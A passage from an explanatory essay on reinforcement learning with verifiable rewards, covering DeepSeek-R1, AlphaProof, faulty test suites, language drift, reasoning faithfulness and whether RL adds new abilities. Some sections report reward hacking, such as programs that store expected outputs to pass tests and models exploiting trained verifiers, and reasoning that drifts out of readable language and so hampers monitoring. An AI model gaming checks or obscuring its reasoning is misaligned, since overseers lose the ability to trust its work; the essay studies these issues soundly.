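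For a small model, imitating a larger model can work better than rewards. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* cites DeepSeek's results for two models with 32 billion parameters. The model trained by reinforcement learning scored 47.0% on the AIME, and the model trained to imitate a larger model's output scored 72.6%. That output contains many more bits than a verdict does, and because a machine wrote it, a model can now learn by imitation without imitating people.

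DeepSeek-R1-Zero improved mainly on questions with checkable answers. On AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares answers to general requests, it scored 24.7%. The finished DeepSeek-R1, which also learned from example answers and preference-based rewards, scored 87.6%.

### AlphaProof

Checking only the final answer is a weak test, because a wrong argument can still end in the right number. A proof checker examines every step. Google DeepMind used one called Lean for its system AlphaProof. Lean is a formal language for mathematics with a small core program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps.

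*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) treats proving as a game played against Lean. The position is the list of facts established so far and goals still to prove. A move is a tactic, a short command that changes this list. In a proof that there is always a prime larger than *n*, for example, one tactic might define *p* as the smallest prime factor of *n*! + 1. Lean then returns the new position, where the goal is to show that *p* is larger than *n*. The system loses one point for each tactic, which rewards short proofs. As in AlphaZero, a network guides a tree search and then trains on the results.

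Unlike AlphaZero, which could begin with random play, AlphaProof began with human writing. Its 3-billion-parameter network first learned to predict about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text. It then trained on about 300,000 steps from proofs people wrote in Lean.

Unlike a chess program, which always starts from the same position, the system also needed many different statements to prove, and people have written relatively few in Lean. DeepMind had a language model translate about a million problems from ordinary language, which gave some 80 million formal statements. Many translations may have changed a problem's meaning, but that did no harm in training because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the translated statement, and Lean could check the result.

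Reinforcement learning made the search much more efficient. With 300 simulations per problem, the final system solved about 30% of past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Earlier versions solved fewer, even with far more simulations. For the hardest problems, the system could train further on variations of the problem. At the 2024 Olympiad, it solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest one in the competition. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, it scored as high as a silver medallist, but it needed several days of computation, whereas human contestants have nine hours.

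If AlphaProof had been trained on different text, it might have failed to find a proof, but Lean would still have rejected a wrong one.

AlphaProof and DeepSeek-R1-Zero were early examples of what is now a standard method. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) attribute models' ability to carry out long programming tasks and solve long-standing mathematical problems mainly to larger-scale RLVR. They cite the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be one unit apart.

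### What people still supply

Both systems depended on people as well as on their verifiers. People chose the subject, decided what would count as success, and wrote most of the material the systems practised on.

| | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | AlphaProof |
|---|---|---|
| Text learned from first | The corpus of DeepSeek-V3 Base | 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, and 300,000 steps from human proofs |
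| Problems | Questions in mathematics, programming and logic | About a million problems in ordinary language |
| Standard of correctness | Known answers and test cases | Lean's axioms and rules, and human definitions |
| Translation into a checkable form | A required format for the answer | 80 million formal statements by a language model that developers had refined with human and synthetic data |

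Lean takes its axioms as given, so it can't reveal a poor choice of them. A less obvious problem is that a formal statement can differ in meaning from the original. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0 and 3 − 5 + 5 equals 5. The familiar rule that *a* − *b* + *b* = *a* is therefore false for natural numbers in Lean. If a translator writes the rule in this form, a prover can correctly disprove it. The disproof is useful practice, but it doesn't show that the rule from school algebra is wrong. Lean can't detect this kind of error because it isn't given the original problem.

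Researchers choose training subjects in which verifiers can check the answers. Guo and colleagues say it is hard to build a reliable reward for tasks such as writing, so for those tasks they used examples prepared by people and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

### When the test is wrong

Suppose someone writing a test suite mistakenly starts `best` at 0, runs this program to get the expected outputs, and records 0 as the right result for the input −4, −1. A model then makes eight attempts at the function. Six are correct, and two also start `best` at 0. The tests pass only the two faulty programs, so those get +1.73 each and the correct ones get −0.58 each.

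In a toy model with one adjustable number, continued training with the wrong test raises the share of faulty programs from 25% to more than half after six updates and to 90% after 18. These figures assume the simplest update, with a step size of 1 and results averaged over many attempts. The wrong test reverses what the model had learned from its training text, which was to get the function right three times out of four.

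An incomplete test does less damage but also corrects less. If the suite contains only lists of positive numbers, programs that start at 0 pass along with correct ones. When all eight attempts pass, all the advantages are zero, and the mistake stays as common as the training text made it. A program that stores the expected outputs would pass too. If such a program passes on a harder problem where the honest attempts fail, training rewards cheating, which may affect the model's character more broadly.

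How well a verifier can correct errors in the training text therefore depends on whether its own errors are independent of them. Testers and forum posters often come from the same profession and may share blind spots. But a tester who runs the program on a list of negative numbers and works out the right answer separately can correct a mistake that everyone on the forum makes. Even good tests don't check everything, as METR's study of AI-written patches showed.

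The danger is greater when the verifier is itself a trained model. Guo and colleagues avoided such verifiers for reasoning tasks because they had seen models learn to exploit them during long training. They did use trained preference models for DeepSeek-R1's general answers, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training could lead to the same exploitation.

### Reasoning that drifts away from ordinary language

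When a reward checks only the final answer, two attempts that reach the same correct answer earn the same reward, whether the reasoning before it is clear, garbled or half in another language. *Language drift* is the movement of a model's written reasoning away from ordinary human language during reinforcement learning. This drift can make it harder for people to monitor what frontier models are doing.

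DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese within a single piece of reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, developers added a reward for the proportion of words in the intended language. This made the text easier to read but slightly reduced performance. Sullivan and Koller point out that bilingual people also mix languages, so the mixing may not be drift in a strict sense.

Sullivan and Koller define drift as the average of

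D(P ‖ π) = Σ P(text) log [P(text) / π(text)]

over prompts, where P is the probability that people would write a given piece of reasoning and answer, and π is the model's probability for it. The quantity grows when the model gives very little probability to things people do write. They then prove three theorems.

The first theorem shows that rewards for correct answers allow unlimited drift from the original model. If the original model is mixed with a policy that always writes the least human-like reasoning possible and then the right answer, the expected reward never falls as that policy's share increases, but the drift grows without limit. The theorem shows only that the reward doesn't prevent drift. It also leaves out GRPO's penalty for moving away from a reference model, though in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training this penalty had a weight of only 0.001, and the developers replaced the reference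 with the current model every 400 steps.

The second theorem is that imitation does limit drift. Imitation trains the model to predict a fixed body of text, which lies at a fixed distance from human language. As long as training doesn't make the model worse at predicting that text, the model can't drift beyond a certain distance from human language.

The third theorem is that any limit on drift also limits the reward a model can earn. Drift includes changes in the answer as well as in the reasoning, so the theorem doesn't prove that readable reasoning must reduce accuracy. For example, if people answer a question wrongly one time in ten, a model's drift approaches infinity as its probability of giving that wrong answer approaches zero, even if the model explains itself in perfect English.

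Sullivan and Koller reply that if a model kept writing the reasoning that leads people to a wrong answer but then gave the right one, the words would have changed meaning. That is true, but some people may reason correctly and clearly about a hard problem even if most don't, and a model could learn to reason like them more often. Sullivan and Koller haven't yet tested the third theorem in an experiment.

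The researchers compared imitation with RLVR on three small base models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They trained each model on GSM8K five times with each method. To measure how readable the reasoning was, they cut it off at various points and had other models predict the final answer from the remaining text, without the question.

Llama's and Gemma's reasoning was harder to follow after RLVR than after imitation, including in versions matched as closely as possible for accuracy. Qwen's was about equally clear after both. Sullivan and Koller think this is because Qwen could already solve many of the problems. About two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after its first answer instead of inventing another question. On this view, reasoning becomes harder to follow when a model has to find new behaviour.

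The explanation is plausible, but it is based on three small models and one set of problems, and Qwen differs from the other two models in more than its initial ability. The comparison may also favour imitation, because its target was GSM8K's own solutions, and the training data of the models that did the guessing could have included text in that style.

In one example of mild drift, a problem says that Siobhan has 2 fewer jewels than Aaron, whose total works out to 25. After RLVR, a Llama model wrote the incorrect equation "2 - 25 = 23" but gave the correct answer, 23.

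### Whether the written reasoning produces the answer

A model's written reasoning can read well without affecting its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, using 40 kinds of puzzle and mainly Qwen2.5-3B. They cut the reasoning off after each token, forced the model to answer, and compared the probability of its original answer at that point with the probability after the full reasoning. If the two are the same from the start, the model had in effect settled on its answer before it wrote any reasoning. They call the average difference the causal importance of the reasoning.

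Their other measure, sufficiency, is whether the reasoning contains enough to work out the answer. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, guesses the answer first from the reasoning alone and then from the reasoning and the question. If the two guesses agree, the reasoning counts as sufficient. Reasoning can pass this test even with steps missing.

During RLVR, causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1. In one task, the model had to apply a series of changes to a grid of numbers. It became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan that never showed the grid between changes.

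Yu and colleagues then trained the model to answer without any reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended low, this worked about as well as training with reasoning, and the models that reasoned were on average 5 percentage points less accurate. On the other tasks, reasoning raised accuracy by about 18 points. So when the reasoning had little causal importance, the model usually didn't need it, and the reward did not favour useful reasoning.

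Two remedies worked. On eight tasks where both measures had ended near zero, the researchers first had the model imitate 64 examples of a stronger model's reasoning, with the final answers left out. After the same reinforcement learning, causal importance ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and sufficiency at about 0.65 instead of below 0.1. Adding one of the two measures to the reward instead also made the reasoning clearer and more important to the answer, with no loss of accuracy.

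That second result is evidence against the more pessimistic reading of Sullivan and Koller's third theorem, at least for small models and puzzles of this kind. DeepSeek's language reward did reduce performance, but only slightly.

The models that Sullivan and Koller studied did use the reasoning they wrote, so low causal importance doesn't explain the drift the researchers observed. When they replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning about a different question, the probability of its original answer dropped sharply. They also cite a 2025 study by Jose, in which frontier models performed considerably worse without the illegible parts of their reasoning. A passage that looks like nonsense to a reader can therefore still help the model reach its answer.

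### Private shorthand or new ideas

Strange wording might mean that a model has found a way of thinking that nobody wrote down. It might also be a familiar method written in a shorthand that is useful to the model but unreadable to most people.

The evidence so far favours the view that the new wording is shorthand. "2 - 25 = 23" is ordinary subtraction with the numbers in the wrong order. Sullivan and Koller also found that Llama and Gemma models had more trouble reading each other's reasoning after RLVR than after imitation, even when they came from the same base model and had trained on the same problems. Their wording drifted in different directions, as one would expect if the reward leaves the wording free and chance decides it. If the new wording reflected something about the problems themselves, separate runs should have converged on it.

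A model can express an idea in ordinary notation without having learned the idea from human-written text. AlphaProof, for example, writes every proof in a language that people designed, and most of its early training was imitation. But it found its Olympiad proofs by searching and checking, without anyone showing it how.

These small models may have had little opportunity to invent a method, since school word problems need only familiar arithmetic. A better test would be to take a hard problem that a model solves in strange language, translate the model's reasoning into plain words, and check whether the method is new or only the wording. The method is new if it appears nowhere in the training text and the translation helps other models or people solve similar problems.

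## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or selects among existing ones

Searching a whole corpus for a method is rarely practical, so researchers usually compare the model before and after reinforcement learning. If the original model can also solve a problem given enough attempts, reinforcement learning probably made an existing ability more reliable. If the original model never solves it, training may have added an ability.

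### Measuring what a model can reach

The comparison relies on pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If *p*, the chance that a single attempt solves a problem, is 0.001, then 1,024 attempts have a 64% chance of including at least one success. If *p* is one in a billion, that chance falls to about one in a million, so in practice the model never finds the solution. For a set of problems, pass@k is the average chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds.

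If a model counted as having an ability whenever it gave the solution any probability at all, no training could ever add an ability. A language model gives every token some probability at every step, so its support (the set of outcomes with non-zero probability) includes every finite text. Even an untrained network that spreads its probability evenly over 100,000 tokens has a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of writing any particular 200-token proof.

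In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) therefore count a question as within a model's *empirical support* if the model produces at least one verified answer in a stated number of attempts.

Whether a model appears able to solve a problem depends on how many attempts it gets. If it fails all *n* attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), which is 2.3% for 128 attempts and 0.04% for 8,192. A model can also get a correct answer by luck. Answers on the AIME, the school competition used to test DeepSeek-R1-Zero, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would be right once in 1,000 tries on average, and 8,192 guesses would almost certainly include the right answer.

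### The case for selection

The best-known evidence for selection comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* Models trained using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) solved more problems than their base models when both had a few attempts per problem, but the base models often caught up when both had many attempts. Six training algorithms gave similar results. The base models could already produce the kind of reasoning the trained models used, and the range of problems a model could solve often narrowed during training. Training a model to imitate a stronger model's answers did widen that range. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model sets an upper bound on what current RLVR methods achieve.

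Training can make a model more accurate while reducing the range of problems it can solve. For example, a base model might solve each of two problems 5% of the time, and after training solve one 90% of the time and the other 0.01% of the time. Its average success rate on a single attempt would rise from 5% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve an average of 51% of them.

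Wu and colleagues found this pattern by comparing eight trained models with their starting models on individual questions. The questions covered mathematics and, for most of the models, science, programming, logic and factual knowledge. In most of the comparisons, each model had at least 1,024 attempts per question. A question counted as gained if only the trained model solved it, and as lost if only the starting model did. All eight trained models lost more questions than they gained. One version of ProRL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, gained 48 and lost 175. Chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so the imbalance is probably real. The imbalance was smaller for two models with 14 billion parameters, which gained 8 and 16 questions and lost 23 each.

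On a hard graph-colouring task, reinforcement learning raised the share of questions the ProRL model solved in one attempt from 12% to 96%. With 2,048 attempts per question, the starting model and the trained model both solved all of them. On a few other tasks, the trained model kept its lead even at the largest number of attempts.

Some of these comparisons probably favour the starting model. On the 2024 AIME, that model solved 28 of 30 problems within 8,192 attempts, and an earlier version of ProRL solved 25. A model whose wrong answers vary more will guess the right number by luck more often, and Wu and colleagues report that some models' final answers became less varied after RLVR. This objection is weaker for programming, where a lucky guess would have to pass every test. ProRL's starting model had also been trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so it may have gained much of the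 benefit of reinforcement learning before the experiment began.

Wu and colleagues avoided that second problem by training the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on the same problems, once with reinforcement learning and once on written solutions. On a test of science and mathematics questions, the model trained by reinforcement learning did better with one attempt (41% against 36%), but the model trained on written solutions did better with 256 attempts (67% against 55%). This supports Yue and colleagues' claim that imitation can widen the range of problems a model can solve where rewards do not.

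### A few different choices

If reinforcement learning mostly selects among existing abilities, a trained model might differ from its base model at only a few points in an answer. Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested this in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) on 120 AIME problems, using Qwen3-4B-Base and a version they had trained with GRPO. Training had raised single-attempt accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%.

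In one experiment, the base model wrote each answer while the model trained with reinforcement learning ran alongside it at every step. Where the two models' most likely next tokens differed, the trained model's token replaced the base model's. This happened at about 4% of positions and raised accuracy to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training.

About a third of the gain came from the first word. The trained model nearly always began with "Alright", and when the researchers made the base model begin with the same word, without changing anything after it, its accuracy rose to 13.2%. The later replacements contributed more, and they worked because they were the trained model's tokens. When the researchers instead inserted the base model's own most likely token at the points of disagreement, accuracy reached only 14.7%.

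The experiment shows that the base model can carry out nearly all the steps of a successful solution, but it is weaker evidence that the base model could choose those steps. The combined answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so 4% is about 250 tokens per answer. If well chosen, those tokens could easily convey more than the roughly ten bits of information in an AIME answer.

### Gains from rewards that carry no information

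Training with useless rewards gives more surprising support for selection. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) credits Shao and colleagues (2025) with first showing that Qwen2.5-Math improves substantially even when the rewards are random or wrong. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) defines three such rewards. A random reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the answer. An inverted reward is 1 for wrong answers and 0 for right ones. The third rewards the answer the model gives most often, in cases where that answer is wrong.

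A random reward carries no information about which answers are correct. If training with it makes a model more accurate, the improvement has to come from the model itself or from a side effect of the update.

Researchers disagree about why random rewards can raise scores. *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes the effect to contamination, meaning that test problems had leaked into the model's earlier training data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* likewise argues that training activates memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that its training problems don't appear in the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math, and attributes the effect mainly to a change in how widely the model spreads its choices. On any of these accounts, a higher score after RLVR doesn't by itself show that the verifier taught the model something. A comparison with random rewards would help to isolate the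 verifier's contribution.

Training can also reward a model for giving its own most common answer. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled several responses to each problem and rewarded each according to how common its final answer was. They prevented the training from adjusting the answer tokens directly, because models trained with other versions of the method had collapsed into giving the same answer to every question. Qwen2.5-7B's average score across nine tests rose from 29.5% to 43.3%, compared with 43.9% for training with the true answers.

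Rewarding agreement with the model's most common answer does carry information, since common answers are more often right than rare ones, but the reward comes from the model itself. When the most common answer is wrong, training reinforces the mistake. Having the true answers mattered more on the hardest mathematics. On the 2024 AIME, the model scored 18.3% after training with true answers and 14.2% after training on agreement.

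### The case for new combinations

The opposing view rests mainly on experiments in which researchers control what a model has learned beforehand. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes one by Yuan and colleagues (2025). They first taught a model to apply the functions *f* and *g* separately, and never showed it *f*(*g*(*x*)), where the output of *g* is the input to *f*. Reinforcement learning then taught it to combine them, and the skill carried over to new settings.

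In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) used questions about invented people, so the original corpus could not contain the answers. Some facts were in biographies that the model had memorised, and others appeared only in the prompt. A question might ask for the occupation of the business partner of a company's new chief editor. If the prompt only names the editor, the model has to remember who the partner is and what they do from the biographies.

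The researchers trained one model on memory questions and prompt questions separately, and another on questions that combined the two. Before reinforcement learning, the first model correctly answered 35% of familiar kinds of combined question and 24% of those that involved a relation it had never practised. The second scored 90% and 18%, so it had learned the familiar patterns but not a general method.

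One model was first trained on the separate skills and another on combined questions, and both then had the same reinforcement learning on combined questions. The model trained on the separate skills still outperformed its version from before reinforcement learning, even when that version got 512 attempts per question. For the model trained on combined questions, the earlier version caught up with 32 attempts. Models that had learned only one of the two skills improved much less on unfamiliar questions. Cheng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning creates new skills when the component skills are present and otherwise only amplifies existing ones.

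The persistent gap is good evidence that training let the model answer some questions it couldn't answer before. But if a solution has a one in 10,000 chance of appearing on each attempt, 512 attempts would find it only about 5% of the time, so the earlier version may have been able to produce some of these answers very rarely. The earlier version also answered at least about a quarter of the combined questions, so it could combine the skills to some extent before reinforcement learning.

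Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the player must reach a target using each given number once. For example, 8 / (3 − 8/3) makes 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8. They removed every puzzle built on the pattern A/B + C from training, including longer versions such as A/B + C + D. After reinforcement learning on the other puzzles, a model with 1.5 billion parameters used the missing patterns correctly.

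The base model could already write expressions of this form, but it very rarely did so for the right puzzles, even with 512 times the training budget. Training taught the model when to use the form, which is closer to practical judgement than to knowledge of arithmetic.

The model did worst on patterns that require planning ahead. To write 8 / (3 − 8/3), for example, it has to commit to dividing before it has worked out the bracket. Of the four-number expressions it wrote in this shape, with a single number divided by an expression containing the other three, 61% were correct, compared with 88% of those that divided one pair of numbers by another.

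Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, propose that new abilities can appear when training makes a model more reliable at each step of a problem. Suppose a problem takes five steps and a model gets each right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, it solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If training raises the success rate per step to 70%, the probability of solving the whole problem rises to 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

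One study trained models only on single steps in four artificial algebraic systems, then tested them on problems with two to five steps. The models' success rates on whole problems closely followed the product of their success rates on the individual steps, and they could solve some problems that they couldn't before. Some skills also got worse, because the training maximised the average reward and so could make the models worse at one kind of problem if that made them better at the rest.

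### Where the results conflict

Part of the dispute is about definitions. Wang and colleagues treat a model as incapable of solving a problem if it fails all 128 attempts. A model with a 0.24% success rate would do so 73% of the time. The same model would almost certainly succeed at least once in the 8,192 attempts that Wu and colleagues allowed on some tests. An improvement from 0.24% to 17% can therefore count as a new ability in the first study and as greater reliability in the second.

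Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested this on chains of small algebra problems. Reinforcement learning helped models solve chains of three to five problems if they had already seen worked examples of two-problem chains. Without those examples it did not help, although the models could solve the individual problems. The paper acknowledges that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

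*OMEGA* (2025) also found that models rarely learned to combine skills they had been trained on separately. They often scored above 69% on each mathematical skill but usually failed on problems that needed both. Accuracy stayed near zero on problems that needed a new strategy. Wang and colleagues had more success training on single steps, probably because an algebraic expression shows the model which operations to perform, whereas OMEGA's problems require it to work out how two methods fit together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) recommends training on combined tasks because this also improves the separate skills, while training only on separate skills may not be enough for the combined tasks.

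Qu ran the most direct test of what makes the difference. The task uses two operations on a string of five digits. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. For example, F turns 48213 into 82134, and G then turns that into 12134. Each problem requires two to four operations, including both F and G.

Three small models learned F, or both F and G, and some also trained on 100 or 300 worked combinations. Qu then trained them all with the same reinforcement learning. The table shows how often they solved new problems on a single attempt before and after reinforcement learning.

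| What the model had studied | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, plus 100 combinations | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| F and G, plus 300 combinations | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

All three models trained separately on F and G could perform each operation almost perfectly, but only Gemma learned from the rewards. This may be because Gemma could already solve a few of the training problems. According to its training records, it had solved six of 2,000 at least once in 64 attempts each before reinforcement learning. The other two models apparently never produced a complete solution for the verifier to reward.

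A model can learn a combination from rewards if it sometimes produces that combination by chance, which probably explains much of the conflict. Cheng and colleagues' models often produced such combinations, and the models in *Select and Improve* that had seen no combinations presumably produced them rarely or never. Yuan and colleagues' model may have succeeded occasionally, as Gemma did.

One of Qu's results doesn't fit the simple view that a model must first learn each skill separately. Models that had learned F and studied 300 combinations, but had never practised G by itself, improved from under 1% to between 17% and 40%. Yet before reinforcement learning they almost always failed at G alone. They had evidently learned to use G only within a longer solution. Qu acknowledges that testing the skills separately may add no predictive power beyond the rate of complete solutions.

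### When a reward favours the right steps

Occasional success is not always enough, because a wrong method can also produce right answers. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, analyse this mathematically. They treat a model as choosing one of several operations at each step, with a reward that depends only on the final answer. For each operation and step, they define the task-advantage ratio,

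ρ = P(success | the model chooses this operation) / P(success | it chooses another).

On average, training makes the operation more likely if ρ is above 1 and less likely if ρ is below 1. If the right operation has a clear advantage at every step, the training needed grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, which is manageable for long solutions.

The parity task from Paren's experiment, which depends on a hidden set of bits, gives correct steps almost no advantage over wrong ones. A model that chooses the wrong set still gets the answer right half the time, so a correct choice at one position helps only if every other choice is correct too. For a row of 20 bits, a correct choice at one position initially makes a correct answer only about 0.0002% more likely than a wrong choice does. Barzilai and colleagues think most reasoning problems are easier, because each wrong step usually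 makes a correct answer less likely.

They also give an example in which the starting model determines the result. The prompt is either 1 or 2, with equal probability, and the model writes two more digits. The verifier always accepts 1, 1, but accepts 2, 2 only if the prompt was 1. Suppose the model ignores the prompt and writes each digit as 1 with probability *p*. If its first digit is 1, it succeeds with probability *p*. If its first digit is 2, it succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)/2. The ratio for writing 1 first is therefore

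ρ = 2p / (1 − p),

which is above 1 only when *p* is above one-third. A model that starts at 0.4 learns to write 1, 1 and always succeeds. A model that starts at 0.25 learns to write 2, 2 and succeeds half the time, even though the verifier is the same and never rejects the better answer.

The analysis assumes that the model already has the operations and that training only changes how often it selects them, so it can't show whether reinforcement learning creates new ones. It does show that training can favor a combination that is more common at the start over the right one, even when the model could readily produce the right one.

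### Solutions that the model stops starting

A single training run can both widen and narrow what a model can do. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown. With 256 attempts per puzzle, the base model solved 23% of puzzles, compared with 60% after 50 training steps and 38% after 275. Some of the early rise came from learning the answer format, since fewer than 3% of the base model's outputs were in a valid form. Over the later steps, though, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 5% to 29%.

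Countdown is useful because a program can list every solution to a puzzle. In 320 attempts, the model found an average of 34% of the solutions after 50 training steps and 11% after 275.

Most of the missing solutions began with openings that the model now rarely chose. For example, a solution that makes 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9 can begin with 4 ×, 7 ×, 5 − or 9 −. When Zhou and Li supplied a rarely chosen opening, the trained model completed a solution that began that way 21% of the time, compared with 2% without help. After only 50 training steps, it had done so 11% of the time with the opening supplied, so further training had made it better at finishing these solutions, although it rarely started them on its own.

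This narrowing tends to reinforce itself. An opening that does badly early in training becomes rarer, so it has fewer chances to succeed and be rewarded later. Some abilities that seem to disappear in comparisons such as Wu and colleagues' may therefore still be present. Zhou and Li recovered some of the lost variety by blending part of the final network with its earlier version, which raised the share of solutions found by 37% without reducing accuracy.

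### What the experiments support

The evidence best fits the view that RLVR can build new combinations of parts the starting model already has, if training sometimes produces a complete combination. These parts can include habits such as checking a result, or the choice of an opening, as well as facts and formulas.

The starting model limits what each round of training can reward, but not necessarily what a whole run can achieve. Suppose a model gets each step of a problem right 10% of the time. It would solve a six-step problem once in a million attempts, but a two-step problem once in a hundred. If training on two-step problems raises its success rate per step to 80%, it will solve 26% of six-step problems. The ability would then look entirely new in any comparison that gave the starting model a practical number of attempts. *Select and Improve* found something similar in models that learned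 to solve longer chains after seeing two-part examples. In Park and colleagues' experiment, a small model trained on puzzles with three and four numbers solved 41% of puzzles with six, given 32 attempts.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always need existing abilities to build on. AlphaGo Zero started with no skill at Go, but every finished game gave it a result to learn from. A language model that started by writing tokens at random would practically never produce a proof, so it would have almost no successes to learn from.

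It is less clear how far these results apply to the largest models. The controlled experiments used models with at most a few billion parameters, artificial tasks, and often only 100 or 150 rounds of training. A much larger model has learned more from its corpus and may produce useful combinations more often, and a longer run gives it more rounds to build on them. The training before reinforcement learning also matters. Qu cites Bansal and colleagues (2026), who found that reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly trained base model could raise its success rate even when the model was allowed many attempts. When they first trained the model to imitate solutions, reinforcement learning mostly made it succeed more often on problems it could already solve.

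A new result in mathematics does not settle the question either, because an original proof can still consist of familiar steps. To settle it, researchers would have to sample the base model a very large number of times on the same problem and check whether any sample contained the key idea. They would also have to agree on what the parts of a research proof are, which is much harder than listing the operations in a Countdown puzzle.

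### Learning to judge a program

A model may learn from its corpus how to trace a loop, that numbers can be negative, and that programmers test unusual inputs. It might still rarely combine these when someone asks whether the `best` program is correct. Training with test results as the reward could make it do so routinely. The corpus would then have supplied most of the knowledge, and the test results would have determined which combinations were reinforced.

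Such a judgement would still depend on the corpus, in that a different corpus could have led to a different judgement, but the verifier can make it easier to correct. If one in 1,000 of the model's attempts uses a sound method that most authors ignore, a run with 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems would contain about 16 examples to reward. If only one in a billion does, the run would almost certainly contain none, so even a perfectly accurate verifier could not help.

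If training rewards only the verdict, a model that answers "Is this program correct?" by tossing a coin will earn a reward about half the time. It will also be right at least once in seven attempts 99% of the time, so pass@k is almost useless for measuring its judgement. Careful reasoning should still do better over many programs, but each program gives only a weak signal. The signal would be stronger if a model that calls a program faulty also had to supply an input on which the program fails, such as −4, −1, because a test can check that input and the model is less likely to find it by luck.

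## Feedback from acting in the world

When a test runs the `best` program on −4, −1, the program returns 0, but the reward records only a failure, which almost any mistake could cause. A model that runs the program itself sees the 0 and can infer that `best` never changed from its starting value.

Environment feedback can carry more information than a pass-or-fail verdict. A voltmeter that reads from 0 to 10 volts in steps of 0.01 can show about 1,000 values, so each reading can carry up to 10 bits, while a verdict carries at most one.

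More importantly, a verifier needs a standard that somebody set beforehand, such as an expected output or a list of axioms, whereas a voltmeter can measure a voltage that nobody knows. Feedback from acting in the world can therefore supply contingent facts, which no amount of computation on a corpus can.

### Reading feedback and learning from it

A model can read an observation as part of its prompt. A coding agent that gets an error message will usually take it into account in its next attempt, but its weights stay the same, so it may repeat the mistake in a new conversation unless somebody saved a note. Training can use the feedback to change the weights, so that it affects what the model does from then on.

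An agent's weights can be trained on the results of its actions without a reward. Agents often learn by imitating expert demonstrations, which show only what follows the expert's actions. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) describes two methods in which the agent also tries its own actions and trains on the results. Implicit world modelling trains the agent to predict what an action will lead to, such as the error page a booking site returns for a badly formatted date. Self-reflection has the agent explain why the expert's action was better than its own alternatives, then trains it on the explanation.

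Both methods used the same number of training steps as imitation, and early experience did better than imitation in every environment and at every model size tested. Self-reflection still takes the expert's choice as the standard, so it can teach an agent why that choice works but is unlikely to show that it was wrong. Predicting results doesn't rely on that standard, so if the usual action leads to an error page, the model can learn that too.

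### How much of an environment people built

People designed every rule of a code interpreter, but running code can still reveal facts that nobody wrote down, such as which version of a library is on a particular machine. In a simulator, people supply the laws, and the feedback follows from those laws, including any mistakes in them. People calibrate a laboratory instrument and choose what to measure with it, but the reading depends on the sample. For an event that hasn't happened yet, people supply only the question and the rules for settling it.

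In an early example from chemistry, *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (2023), Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues had GPT-4 propose conditions for a reaction and then told it the measured yield, over many rounds. Its proposals tended to improve as it received more results. The yields came from published experiments, so the researchers could compare each proposal with the alternatives, but GPT-4 may have seen some of the data in training. The model learned only within its prompt, so a fresh copy would have had to start again.

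### Training on events after the text ends

Forecasting separates feedback from the corpus most cleanly, because the outcome comes later than the text. A model whose training text ends in April 2025 can't have read who became prime minister of Ukraine that July. Researchers can use events that have already happened, as long as the model hasn't read about them, so they don't have to wait for new outcomes.

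Most of these experiments reward a model with the Brier score. If the model gives an event probability *p*, the penalty is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. When the event's true chance is *q*, the average penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

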